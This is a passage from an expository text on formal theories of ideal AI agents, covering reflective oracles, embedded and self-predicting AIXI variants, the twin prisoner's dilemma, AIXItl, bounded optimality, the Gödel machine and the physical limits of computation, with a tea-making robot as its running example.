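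The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds ½, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle returns yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$.

- If $r$ is below ½, the program's probability is above ½, so the oracle must always say yes. That makes $r = 1$, a contradiction.
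- If $r$ is above ½, the oracle must always say no, which makes $r = 0$, another contradiction.
- If $r = ½$, the program's probability is exactly ½, and the oracle is free to flip a fair coin.

The same thing happens between two robots. Suppose the tea robot leaves the kitchen by one of two doors, and a second robot tries to pick the same door while the tea robot tries to pick a different one. If either robot's choice could be predicted with certainty, the other would exploit the prediction, and the first would then do better to switch doors, making the prediction wrong. The consistent solution is for each robot to choose at random, with equal probability for each door.

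When a program might run forever, a reflective oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, consistently but otherwise arbitrarily, so every program has a complete set of probabilities. Another program can then find any of these probabilities by repeated halving, with ten questions to the oracle narrowing it to an interval of width 1/1,024. A program with the oracle can therefore calculate a mixture over all programs with the oracle and follow the best policy for that mixture. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the resulting list of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategy for every reasonable prior over the list, a form of closure that AIXI lacks.

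The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to approximate one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) provides a way by proving that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. The agents that use this oracle are therefore limit-computable too. AIXI in its original form is not, so the agent that can reason about copies of itself is easier to approximate. The paper also shows that although such an oracle answers questions about the output of programs, programs cannot use it to decide which programs halt, because its random answers remove too much information.

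Wyeth and colleagues show that when agents of this kind play a repeated game with known rules, they learn to play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. If the rules are unknown, the same holds for agents that explore by Thompson sampling, though a robot exploring this way could try actions that break it.

### An agent unsure of its own policy

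In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has beliefs about its own policy as well as about the world. AIXI plans by searching through everything it could do until the end of its life. Self-AIXI considers only its next action and assumes that afterwards it will behave as it predicts. Once it has learned that it always picks the best next action, its predictions include that habit, so looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

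For this to work, Self-AIXI's true policy must be among those it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this but didn't show how to arrange it. Reflective oracles provide a way. Catt and colleagues also assumed that the agent's errors about its own future don't get much worse when it departs from its usual behaviour, and conjectured that this holds for all reasonable lists of hypotheses.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues published in November 2025, refutes the conjecture. For some computable environment and some choice of reference machine, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never comes to act optimally, even by its own beliefs about the world. For example, a tea robot waiting by the door might wrongly predict that if it took a step towards the kettle, it would turn straight back. It therefore sees no value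 in taking the step, stays where it is, and never finds out that it would have gone on to make the tea. Having the agent look further ahead as time passes avoids this failure.

Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about its environment, so what it learns about itself doesn't help it predict the robot next to it, even if both run the same program.

### Beliefs about whole universes

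Meulemans and colleagues merge the two sets. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, and each universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts. The agent predicts with a weighted mixture of universes, $\rho$. If it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of each universe changes to

$$w(\lambda\mid ha) = w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},$$

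so universes in which that action was likely gain weight. Percepts change the weights in the same way. This is joint AIXI's rule, now applied to a list that contains the agent.

For example, suppose the robot considers two universes equally probable. In one, both robots in the kitchen run a program that goes to the left counter 90 percent of the time. In the other, their program goes left 10 percent of the time. Before it moves, the robot gives the other one a 50 percent chance of going left. If it goes left, its probability for the first universe rises to 90 percent, and the chance that the other robot also goes left becomes $0.9\cdot0.9 + 0.1\cdot0.1 = 0.82$. If it goes right, the chance that the other goes left is 0.18. Each robot's choice is evidence about the program they share, even though neither robot influences the other.

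Unlike AIXI's list, this one can also include a universe in which steam gets into the robot's computer and its arm moves at random from then on. Whether the robot benefits depends on how it plans. The optimal planner that Meulemans and colleagues define ignores its forecast of its own actions and searches through all policies as though it could carry out any of them. A robot that plans this way might expect its arm to keep moving steadily after the steam gets in, and treat those imagined movements as evidence that the steam did no harm. Their more limited planner looks $k$ steps ahead and estimates the value of everything after that from how it expects to behave. It would take the damage into account if it already gave the steam hypothesis enough weight.

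### When the predictions converge

The central theorem concerns the true universe, $\upsilon$, which results from combining the robot's actual policy with its actual environment. It has two conditions.

1. **A grain of truth.** There is a constant $C > 0$ such that $\rho(h) \ge C\,\upsilon(h)$ for every history $h$. Giving $\upsilon$ any positive starting weight is enough.
2. **A grain of uncertainty.** $\rho$ gives some positive probability to every history and every action. This avoids the division by zero that arises when a robot considers an action it was certain not to take. Including one universe in which everything happens by coin flips is enough.

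Then, with probability 1, the robot's predictions of its whole future, including its own actions, converge to the probabilities under the true universe. This doesn't require the world to be stable, so the other robot can be learning too.

The hard part is meeting the first condition, because the true universe contains the robot's policy, which depends on the robot's prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe therefore also changes the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions. One extends reflective oracles from environments to universes. The other is a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the predictions of $\rho$ itself. It doesn't reassign the missing probability of programs that run forever, which makes it more like Solomonoff's original theory. However, all agents that use it must have the same prior, and each can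 query it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

They also argue that a preference for short programs makes an agent expect others to resemble it. For example, a robot with a 1,000-bit policy might share a kitchen, which takes 500 bits to describe, with a second robot that has the same policy. Separate descriptions take 1,000 bits for the first robot's policy and 1,500 for its environment, including the second robot. A joint description takes little more than 1,500 bits in total, because the shared program has to appear only once. It therefore gets about $2^{1000}$ times the weight that separate beliefs would give it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the universal prior links policy and environment in this way for any reference machine, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

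This should help the robot predict similar agents sooner, since a shorter description gives a smaller bound on its total prediction error. But the bound may be loose, and Meulemans and colleagues give examples in which linked and separate beliefs lead to identical predictions. On average over the agent's own prior, linked beliefs never lead to worse predictions than separate ones.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

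Linked beliefs can change what the robot does as well as what it predicts. For example, two copies of the tea robot serve different guests from one kettle. They choose at the same moment, and each can either cooperate by taking half the water or defect by trying to take all of it. The first robot's payoffs are as follows, and the second robot's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
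|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Robot defects** | 5 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the twin acts as the robot does, whichever action the robot takes. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that one takes it. Cooperating is then worth $3p$, and defecting is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$. Cooperating is better when

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

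At $p = 0.9$, the robot expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At $p = 0.6$, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it should defect even though the twin will probably make the same choice.

A causal decision theorist objects that the robot's choice has no effect on the twin's, so the probability $c$ that the twin cooperates is the same whatever the robot does. Cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth $5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c$, so defecting is better by $1 + c$ for every value of $c$. On this view, the evidential reasoner confuses getting good news with bringing about a good result. For example, if robots with a worn bearing tend to recharge early, then putting off recharging is evidence that a robot's bearing is less worn, but it does not reduce the wear.

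Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning is correct for an agent that stands outside its world. Such an agent's action is an intervention, so it makes sense to ask what the action changes while everything else stays fixed. But a robot deliberates inside its world, and nothing outside that world alters the result. If the robot treated its choice as an intervention, it would have to discard true information about its twin. It would then predict less accurately, and both robots would get 1 instead of 3.

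The reply is convincing about prediction, since a robot that expects its twin to cooperate while it defects is very probably wrong. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a causal theorist can accept those predictions and still say that the robot should choose by what its action causes. The worn bearing is also a problem for evidential theorists, unless the robot already knows enough about its own reasons that postponing the charge tells it nothing new. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases for decades. The question is easier for an engineer who chooses one program for both robots, because that choice causes both actions, and two cooperators get 3 each while two defectors get 1 each.

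### How a robot might learn that it has a twin

Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version of the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each robot cares only about the current round. At the start, each robot assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from a long list. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once a robot is more than 50 percent sure it faces a copy.

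Both robots really are copies, so they always act alike, and each round of agreement is evidence for the copy hypothesis. Let $\alpha = 0.1$, and suppose each round of defection eliminates half of the remaining weight on the list, at least for the first few rounds. After three rounds of mutual defection, each robot assigns the copy hypothesis a probability of 47 percent. After four rounds, the probability is 64 percent, and both robots cooperate from the fifth round on.

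Two identical robots might also defect forever. This happens if policies that keep defecting against a defector make up 20 percent of the list's weight, because agreement is then much weaker evidence that the other robot is a copy, and the probability of a copy never rises above 36 percent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions supports a large $\alpha$, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That is a good reason to take the copy hypothesis seriously, but the exact value of $\alpha$ depends on the reference machine, and in this example that value determines whether the robots cooperate.

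### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation in the single-round dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either robot would gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define equilibria without assuming that the other's strategy stays fixed.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how others resemble it, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If each twin believes "I cooperate if and only if the other does", both cooperate, and both see what they expected. An embedded equilibrium is stricter because all agents must share one account of how their policies depend on each other, and they use it to judge even actions that none of them takes. Mutual cooperation between twins is also an embedded equilibrium if the shared account allows only matching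 actions.

In repeated games where everyone sees every action and knows the rewards, agents that meet the two conditions eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also start with the same mixture of universes, their behaviour gets close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

Outside such games, the guarantee is much weaker. When agents have to learn the rewards, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Two robots could stand by the door forever, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. Linked beliefs can also lead to this, because a robot might take the mere fact that it moved as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adding deliberate exploration but leave open how to do so safely.

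An agent with AIXI's separation between self and world can also cooperate in this wider setting if it believes that the environment copies its actions, so that its own cooperation causes the other robot's. It may then behave the same way as the embedded agent, though its explanation is false. The embedded theory adds a reason to give the relevant hypothesis a high prior, because identical robots are common, unlike kitchens that copy a robot's actions.

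### What remains idealised

All the agents with a full grain of truth need unlimited computation. The embedded versions of AIXI are incomputable, and so are some of the universes on their lists. Limit-computability is little help to a robot that has limited time to act. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main and serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle. An agent that already has unlimited computation also gains nothing from a faster processor, and they add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

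The agents must also consult the same oracle. Where several sets of mutual beliefs would be consistent, the oracle already fixes one, so the agents don't have to find a common one themselves. Two robots from different manufacturers that meet in a doorway have no shared oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this a kind of "precomputed consistency" and would like to replace it with consistency that agents could reach on their own.

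Any practical approximation, such as a neural network that predicts both its own actions and its observations, will probably lack a grain of truth. Nobody has shown whether its predictions would then be slightly worse or fail badly. The theory also doesn't yet cover a robot that rewrites its program or goal and tries to keep its successor faithful to the original.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, departs further from AIXI. Its hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and the agent plans for the worst case within a set. A hypothesis can then describe some features of the kitchen correctly and leave the rest unspecified, so the agent's list of hypotheses doesn't need to include a complete description of the true world. The theory also describes the world without giving the agent a special place in it, and the agent has to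 infer which computations the world is running, including its own.

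## Setting limits on computing time and memory

The agents that can predict themselves and their twins all need unlimited computation. The tea robot has one computer in its chest, and the kettle will boil in three minutes whether or not that computer has finished computing. Models of ideal agents differ greatly in how much computation they assume.

| Computing the model assumes | What the agent can do with it | Example |
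|---|---|---|
| More than any computer could do, even with endless time | Compare the exact values of all plans | AIXI in its original form |
| Endless time, with answers that eventually settle | Approach the best plan without knowing when it has arrived | AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best reward |
| A finite but enormous amount | Finish every calculation | AIXItl |
| One particular computer and a clock | Whatever the best program for that computer achieves in time | A "bounded-optimal" agent |

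Leike and Hutter's limit-computable agent has a provisional choice of cupboard whenever a guest interrupts it, but the choice may be bad.

### Why some theorists ignore the limits at first

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because a move doesn't follow from the position the way each step of a sum follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. Unlike Poe, Shannon knew what a chess program had to compute, even though no computer could run his program. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

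The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* uses this history to defend studying AI in the same order. It argues that someone who can't say how to solve a problem with infinite computing power doesn't yet understand the problem, and can't solve it with less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this approach the methodology of unbounded analysis.

The article also describes two ways the method can fail. One is to simplify the problem until the hard part is gone. For example, an agent could decide whether to trust its successor by simulating it exactly, but then the agent would have to be larger than its successor, which rules out most upgrades. The other is to represent the hard part with a symbol without saying how to calculate it. For example, a theorist could add a term to AIXI's equation for "the expected value of everything that damages the robot's computer". Orseau and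 Ring's $\rho$ is close to such a term, though they do suggest a candidate for it.

Unlimited computing can also make hard tasks look easy. Hutter gives the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a cipher that is secure because factoring large numbers takes so long. AIXI needs very little information to learn to read these messages, because a short program can factor the number used to encrypt them and then decrypt them. AIXI doesn't penalize the program for its running time, even though it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

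Pei Wang objects to starting from an ideal agent with unlimited computing, because he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, finds Wang's argument convincing. The history of chess gives some support to both sides. Shannon's search tree came first, but progress over the next 47 years came largely from finding which parts of the tree a program could skip.

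### AIXItl's search over programs and proofs

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, limits programs to $l$ bits and to time $t$ per step. Hutter first considered applying such limits only to the universal prior in AIXI's equation, by dropping every hypothesis about the world that was too long or too slow. The agent would still have to plan by brute force through all sequences of actions and percepts. It would provably do at least as well as other brute-force planners with less time, but Hutter points out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very poorly.

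AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program $p$ that outputs, at every step, an action and an estimate $w$ of the total reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. By itself this rule would be useless, because a tiny program could always output "stand still" and an estimate of a million. So AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that, after every possible history,

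$$w^p_t \le V^p_\xi(h_{<t}).$$

Here $V^p_\xi$ is the reward that $p$ would earn on average under the universal prior. No program can calculate this value exactly, but a program can approach it from below by adding up the contributions of more and more hypotheses. Its estimate is provably never too high, no matter when it stops.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
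2. It discards those longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program doesn't finish within time $t$, its estimate counts as 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, reads the next percept and returns to the third instruction.

The time per step is roughly $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 100$ and $t$ equal to one million operations, that is

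$$2^{100} \times 10^6 \approx 1.3\times10^{36}$$

operations for a single action. A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about 40 billion years. And 100 bits can hold only about 12 characters of ordinary text, so none of these programs could contain much about kitchens. Each extra bit doubles the cost.

Checking the proofs takes even longer, about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, though AIXItl does this only once. A proof about a program is normally longer than the program. If the proofs are 1,000 bits long, the robot needs about $10^{307}$ operations before it can move. Hutter suggests replacing this blind enumeration with advanced theorem provers, which are far more capable now than when he wrote in 2003. But he expects it will be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ without losing generality.

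Provably, no program within the limits on length, time and proof can justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons.

First, the theorem ranks programs by how much reward they can prove they will earn, and good behaviour may be hard to justify with a proof. Suppose one candidate is a small neural network that would earn a reward of 0.9 by guiding the robot's hand, but can prove no more than 0.1. Another would earn 0.6 and can prove 0.5. AIXItl follows the second.

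The programs also have to continue one another's plans. One may start pouring the water, and another may take over while the kettle is still in mid-air. Hutter compares this to continuing a stranger's game of chess.

Finally, the comparison is unequal, because AIXItl uses up to $2^l$ times as much computation per step as the programs it beats. The theorem doesn't show that it would beat other programs allowed $10^{36}$ operations per action, and presumably some of those would be much better.

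### Finite worlds

With $l = 300$, there are about $2\times10^{90}$ candidate programs. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe can register about $10^{90}$ bits, based on the number of distinct quantum states available to it. If AIXItl needed even one bit of memory for each candidate, it would need more than that matter could provide. If gravity can also store information, Lloyd's estimate rises to $10^{120}$ bits, which would allow programs only about 100 bits longer.

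Hibbard takes the lower figure as a reason to drop infinite machines from the theory altogether. A universe with $10^{90}$ bits is a machine with at most $2^{10^{90}}$ states, and that is finite, though hardly trivial. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he describes possible worlds by "finite stochastic loop programs". These have a fixed amount of memory, and every loop has a set number of repetitions. They can also make random choices. After history $h$, the agent adopts the single program

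$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in $h$, given the actions.

For example, suppose the tea robot tries a kettle's switch three times, and the light comes on, stays off, and comes on again. A program in which the light works 80 percent of the time gives this history a probability of $0.8\times0.2\times0.8 = 0.128$. Another program contains the list "on, off, on" and gives the history a probability of 1. The second program ranks higher only if it is less than about 3 bits longer than the first, since $2^{-3} = 0.125$.

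Such lists also guarantee that the search for $\lambda(h)$ ends. If a program that lists the whole history is $n$ bits long, no program longer than $n$ bits can score higher, so the agent only has to check finitely many programs. AIXI's search has no such limit. But $n$ grows as the robot sees more, and the search time grows exponentially with the length of the history. A single 10,000-bit camera image could require checking around $2^{10{,}000}$ programs. Hibbard concedes that the procedure isn't practical and that an agent inside a finite universe couldn't carry it out.

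A finite model still needs a prior that makes some worlds more likely than others. Hibbard proves that every agent earns the same reward on average if all machines of a given size that never return to an earlier state are equally likely. Past observations don't help predict the future across these worlds, so a robot that remembers which cupboards it has opened does no better than one that stands by the door. To avoid this, he writes the worlds as programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, between a minimum and a maximum length.

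### The best program for a given machine

An agent in a finite world can be computable and still far too slow. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian therefore introduced feasibility, a stricter property than computability. Behaviour is feasible on a machine $M$ if some program running on $M$ produces it at the right moment. A chess program that searches to the end of the game chooses the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time.

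They define the ideal as the best program instead of the best action:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

$\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each, and $V$ is the expected utility of running a program $p$ on $M$ in those environments. The program $p^*$ in $\mathcal{L}_M$ with the highest $V$ is called bounded-optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program must do best. Some program therefore always meets this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality.

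Suppose the kettle's switch has stuck and the water is about to boil over. The robot has three procedures for deciding what to do.

| Procedure | Running time | Expected reward of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 2 seconds | 0.5 |
| Short search | 5 seconds | 0.8 |
| Full plan | 7 seconds | 0.9 |

If the robot knows that the water will spill in exactly six seconds, the best program runs only the short search. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program among those that run such procedures one after another runs only the single best procedure that finishes in time. On a computer 20 percent faster, the full plan would take 5.8 seconds and become the best choice, so the ideal behaviour depends on the hardware.

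The answer changes if the robot doesn't know the deadline. Suppose the water could spill at any moment in the next ten seconds, all equally likely, and the robot will act on its best answer so far when it sees the water reach the rim. The short search alone is worth $0.5\times0.8 = 0.40$, because half the time the water spills before the search finishes. The reflex alone is also worth 0.40, and the full plan only 0.27. But the robot can run the reflex first and then the short search, which finishes after seven seconds. The chance that the deadline falls between two and seven seconds is 50 percent, and the chance that it comes later is 30 percent, so this program is worth

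$$0.5\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.8 = 0.49.$$

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a model of a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures did about 7 percent better than the best single procedure on the same hardware. The sequence also performed better when letters arrived irregularly, an advantage that would be useful for an agent working in a kitchen.

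Finding the exact optimum is usually infeasible, so a looser standard is useful. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if there is some fixed $k$ such that, on a machine $k$ times faster, its worst-case performance in sufficiently complex environments would at least match that of any other program on the original machine. A single program can meet this standard for all deadlines. It runs, in order, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. A program designed for a five-second deadline can't beat the eight-second program, which finishes after $1+2+4+8 = 15$ seconds. On a machine four times faster, that takes 3.75 seconds, which is within the five-second deadline. The same arithmetic works for every deadline, so a machine four times faster is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline in advance.

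Memory limits can change which behaviour is best. If two agents with unlimited reasoning play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they defect throughout, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's 1985 result that almost complete cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the players' memories are small enough. In the simplest case, an agent has fewer internal states than there are rounds, so it can't count to the last one.

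Bounded optimality seems the right standard for the tea robot's decisions about when to stop thinking. It has the same form as Orseau and Ring's equation, with one maximum over programs, but it assumes that the machine $M$ always works. It therefore accounts for the time the robot spends thinking, but not for the chance that steam damages its processor. The designer also has to supply the probabilities of the environments and then find the program, which are both large jobs.

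### The speed prior and the Gödel machine

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, is a variant of the universal prior that gives less weight to slow programs as well as long ones. In a simple version that Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied in 2016, a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $s$ steps to reproduce the data gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}/s$. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps gets about the same weight as a 120-bit program that takes one step.

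Dividing each program's weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length, by the number of steps it takes makes the prior computable. The weights $2^{-\ell}$ add up to at most 1, so after the division the programs that take more than $s$ steps have a combined weight below $1/s$, and an agent can ignore them once $s$ is large enough.

The speed prior is questionable as a belief about the world. It assigns a low probability to a kitchen whose physics is slow to calculate, but real physics may be slow to calculate. Hutter mentions the chemistry of biomolecules as an environment that is hard to compute. The speed prior is easier to defend as a practical rule. A robot that has three minutes can't use an exact theory of steam that takes a year to run, so it may as well prefer a rougher, faster one.

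The Gödel machine, from 2003, looks for a better program while the agent is working. It starts with any program for acting and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the machine's hardware, code and goal, and what its designers know about the environment. The machine rewrites its code once it finds a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected utility than keeping the present code and searching further. The new code may also replace the proof search. The tea robot could start with a slow way of searching cupboards and switch once it had proved that another way would save enough time.

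Unlike AIXItl, such a machine doesn't have to check every proof before its first action. But it also depends on proof, so it will never adopt an improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements will always be unprovable from its axioms. Nothing limits how long it takes to find the first useful rewrite. Its proofs also rely on an accurate description of the hardware. If the axioms leave out steam, the robot can prove that a rewrite is safe when it isn't.

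### A robot with a small stage

Theorists can also choose the machine first and build the limits into it. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) describes a robot whose brain is a Conscious Turing Machine. The design borrows from Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness works like a theatre, with many unconscious processes as the audience for one small stage.

The audience consists of $2^{24}$ processors, about 17 million. The Blums picked this number to roughly match the number of columns in the human cortex. The processors all run at once and compete to put information on the stage, which holds one chunk at a time. The winning chunk goes out to all the processors. No central program is in charge. The main message in a chunk has at most eight words of an internal language, and each word is a pair of numbers that gives a processor and a time. The machine has a fixed lifetime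 of $2^{34}$ clock ticks, which is about 68 years at eight ticks a second.

By these figures, the stage can hold very little information at once. A processor number takes 24 bits and a time takes 34, so eight words come to at most 464 bits. Suppose one of the tea robot's processors sends the question "Where are the cups?" to the stage. Another might then send the message that cups are usually in the cupboard above the sink, and a third that this cupboard has a glass door. Every processor receives each message, but only one message can be broadcast at a time.

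Blum and Blum want to explain consciousness and argue that a robot built this way would have it. They don't claim that the design makes the best use of its hardware. One could apply bounded optimality to their machine by asking which programs its 17 million processors should run, but their model doesn't specify this. An older program, Hayek, at least had a way to discourage waste. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes how it solved block-stacking puzzles with about 1,000 small agents that paid one another for their work and, in some experiments, also paid for computing resources. Agents that contributed nothing went bankrupt and disappeared.

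### What approximations of AIXI have achieved

AIXI's equation is hard to compute because it includes a mixture over all programs and a search through all possible futures. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011), Joel Veness and colleagues replaced both. Their agent samples possible futures at random instead of searching them all, and predicts with a much smaller mixture called context tree weighting.

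Every model in this smaller mixture predicts the next bit from up to $D$ of the bits just before it, and the models differ in how many of those bits they use in each situation. The number of models is $T(D) = 1 + T(D-1)^2$, with $T(0) = 1$, which gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 models for $D = 1$ to $5$. The models share so many parts that the agent can update all 458,330 by changing six entries in a tree. AIXItl is so slow because it has to run its candidates one at a time.

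One of the tasks was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until rock beats it and then play paper. Losing to rock takes away 1 point but guarantees a win in the next round. If a win earns 1 point, this strategy averages 0.25 points a round, the highest average possible. Other tasks were Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. With enough computing, the agent reached optimal performance on all three.

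These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agent's memory for patterns on these tasks was between 32 and 96 bits, which is a tiny fraction of one camera image and too little for a tea-making robot to remember which cupboard it had just opened.

Learned predictors soon handled far larger inputs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepMind's 2013 system learned seven Atari games from the screen and the score. It received 7,056 grey-scale pixels at a time, and a neural network learned to predict the reward each action would lead to. It beat earlier learning systems on six of the games and expert human players on three. The system had no separate model of the game and did no planning. The household robots that tidied rented homes in 2026 also rely on neural networks, and no theorem shows how close any of them comes to the best possible behaviour.

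AIQI, the ideal agent from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, narrows this gap between theory and practice because it is provably near-optimal but works much as the Atari system did. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee built a small version that uses context tree weighting and compared it with the 2011 agent on the three tasks above. Given the same limited computing time, the new agent earned more reward on all three because it spends no time on planning. The comparison is weak evidence about which agent is better with ample computing time. To save time, Kim and Lee cut the older agent to 40 simulated futures per action on the grid task.

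The small version also falls far short of what the proof requires. AIQI predicts the reward over the next $H$ steps, so it has to wait $H$ steps to check a prediction. It therefore uses $N$ predictors in turn, where $N$ is at least $H$. In the experiments, $H$ and $N$ were between 2 and 12. For a tea robot with ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.9999$ and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires $N$ to be about 177,000 and $H$ about 138,000, which means the robot would wait almost four hours to check each prediction.

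AIQI can also draw the wrong lesson from another person's experience. Suppose the robot studies the records of a clumsy person who nearly always spills the tea when using the good teapot, and always earns a small reward by using a mug. AIQI learns how much reward followed each choice in those records, so it picks the mug. AIXI would learn what the teapot does when someone holds it steadily, and would then hold it that way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail this way however long the records are, which is a serious drawback for a robot that has to learn from recordings of people at work.

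## Counting energy, materials and real time

A bounded-optimal program makes the best use of one computer before a deadline, but the theory assumes the computer always has power and never overheats. It also leaves out the water, the kettle and the work of moving the robot's arms, unless the designer adds them to the utility function. The tea robot uses the same battery to think and to lift the kettle. Roy and colleagues want robots to know their own limits on energy and power, and suggest these limits could influence which models of the world a robot prefers to learn.

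### Physical limits on computing

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits that apply to any AI, however intelligent. Three of them concern computing. In the table, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the temperature in kelvin, $h$ is Planck's constant, $\hbar = h/2\pi$, and $c$ is the speed of light.

| Limit | Formula | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer: least heat from erasing one bit | $k_B T\ln 2$ | $2.87\times10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K | The operation destroys information, and the heat goes into surroundings at temperature $T$ |
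| Bremermann: highest processing rate for a mass $m$ | $mc^2/h$ | $1.36\times10^{50}$ bits per second for 1 kg | The energy of the entire mass goes into processing |
| Bekenstein: most information in a sphere of radius $R$ and energy $E$ | $2\pi RE/(\hbar c\ln 2)$ | $2.6\times10^{43}$ bits for 1 kg and a radius of 1 m | $E$ includes the energy of the mass, and gravity inside the sphere is weak |

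Landauer's limit applies because resetting a memory cell to 0 leaves it in the same state whether it held 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the difference must pass into the surroundings as heat. Flipping a bit doesn't have to release this heat, because a second flip restores the original value.

Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, in which a system with more energy can change faster. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) uses a later version by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which allows a computer with energy $E$ at most $2E/h$ operations per second, or about $3.0\times10^{33}$ per joule.

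Present computers are far below the physical limits on speed and storage. A one-kilogram computer at Bremermann's limit would take about $10^{-14}$ seconds to do the $1.3\times10^{36}$ operations that AIXItl needs for one action. But it would have to convert its whole mass into usable energy, so the robot would be carrying the energy equivalent of 21 megatons of TNT.

### The energy bill for one action

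If each of AIXItl's operations erases one bit at room temperature, a single action needs at least

$$1.27\times10^{36}\times 2.87\times10^{-21} \approx 3.6\times10^{15}\ \text{joules}.$$

A one-megaton explosion releases about $4.2\times10^{15}$ joules. At ten actions a second, the robot would use more than a thousand times as much power as all of humanity. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would reduce the minimum heat it must give off by a factor of 100, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

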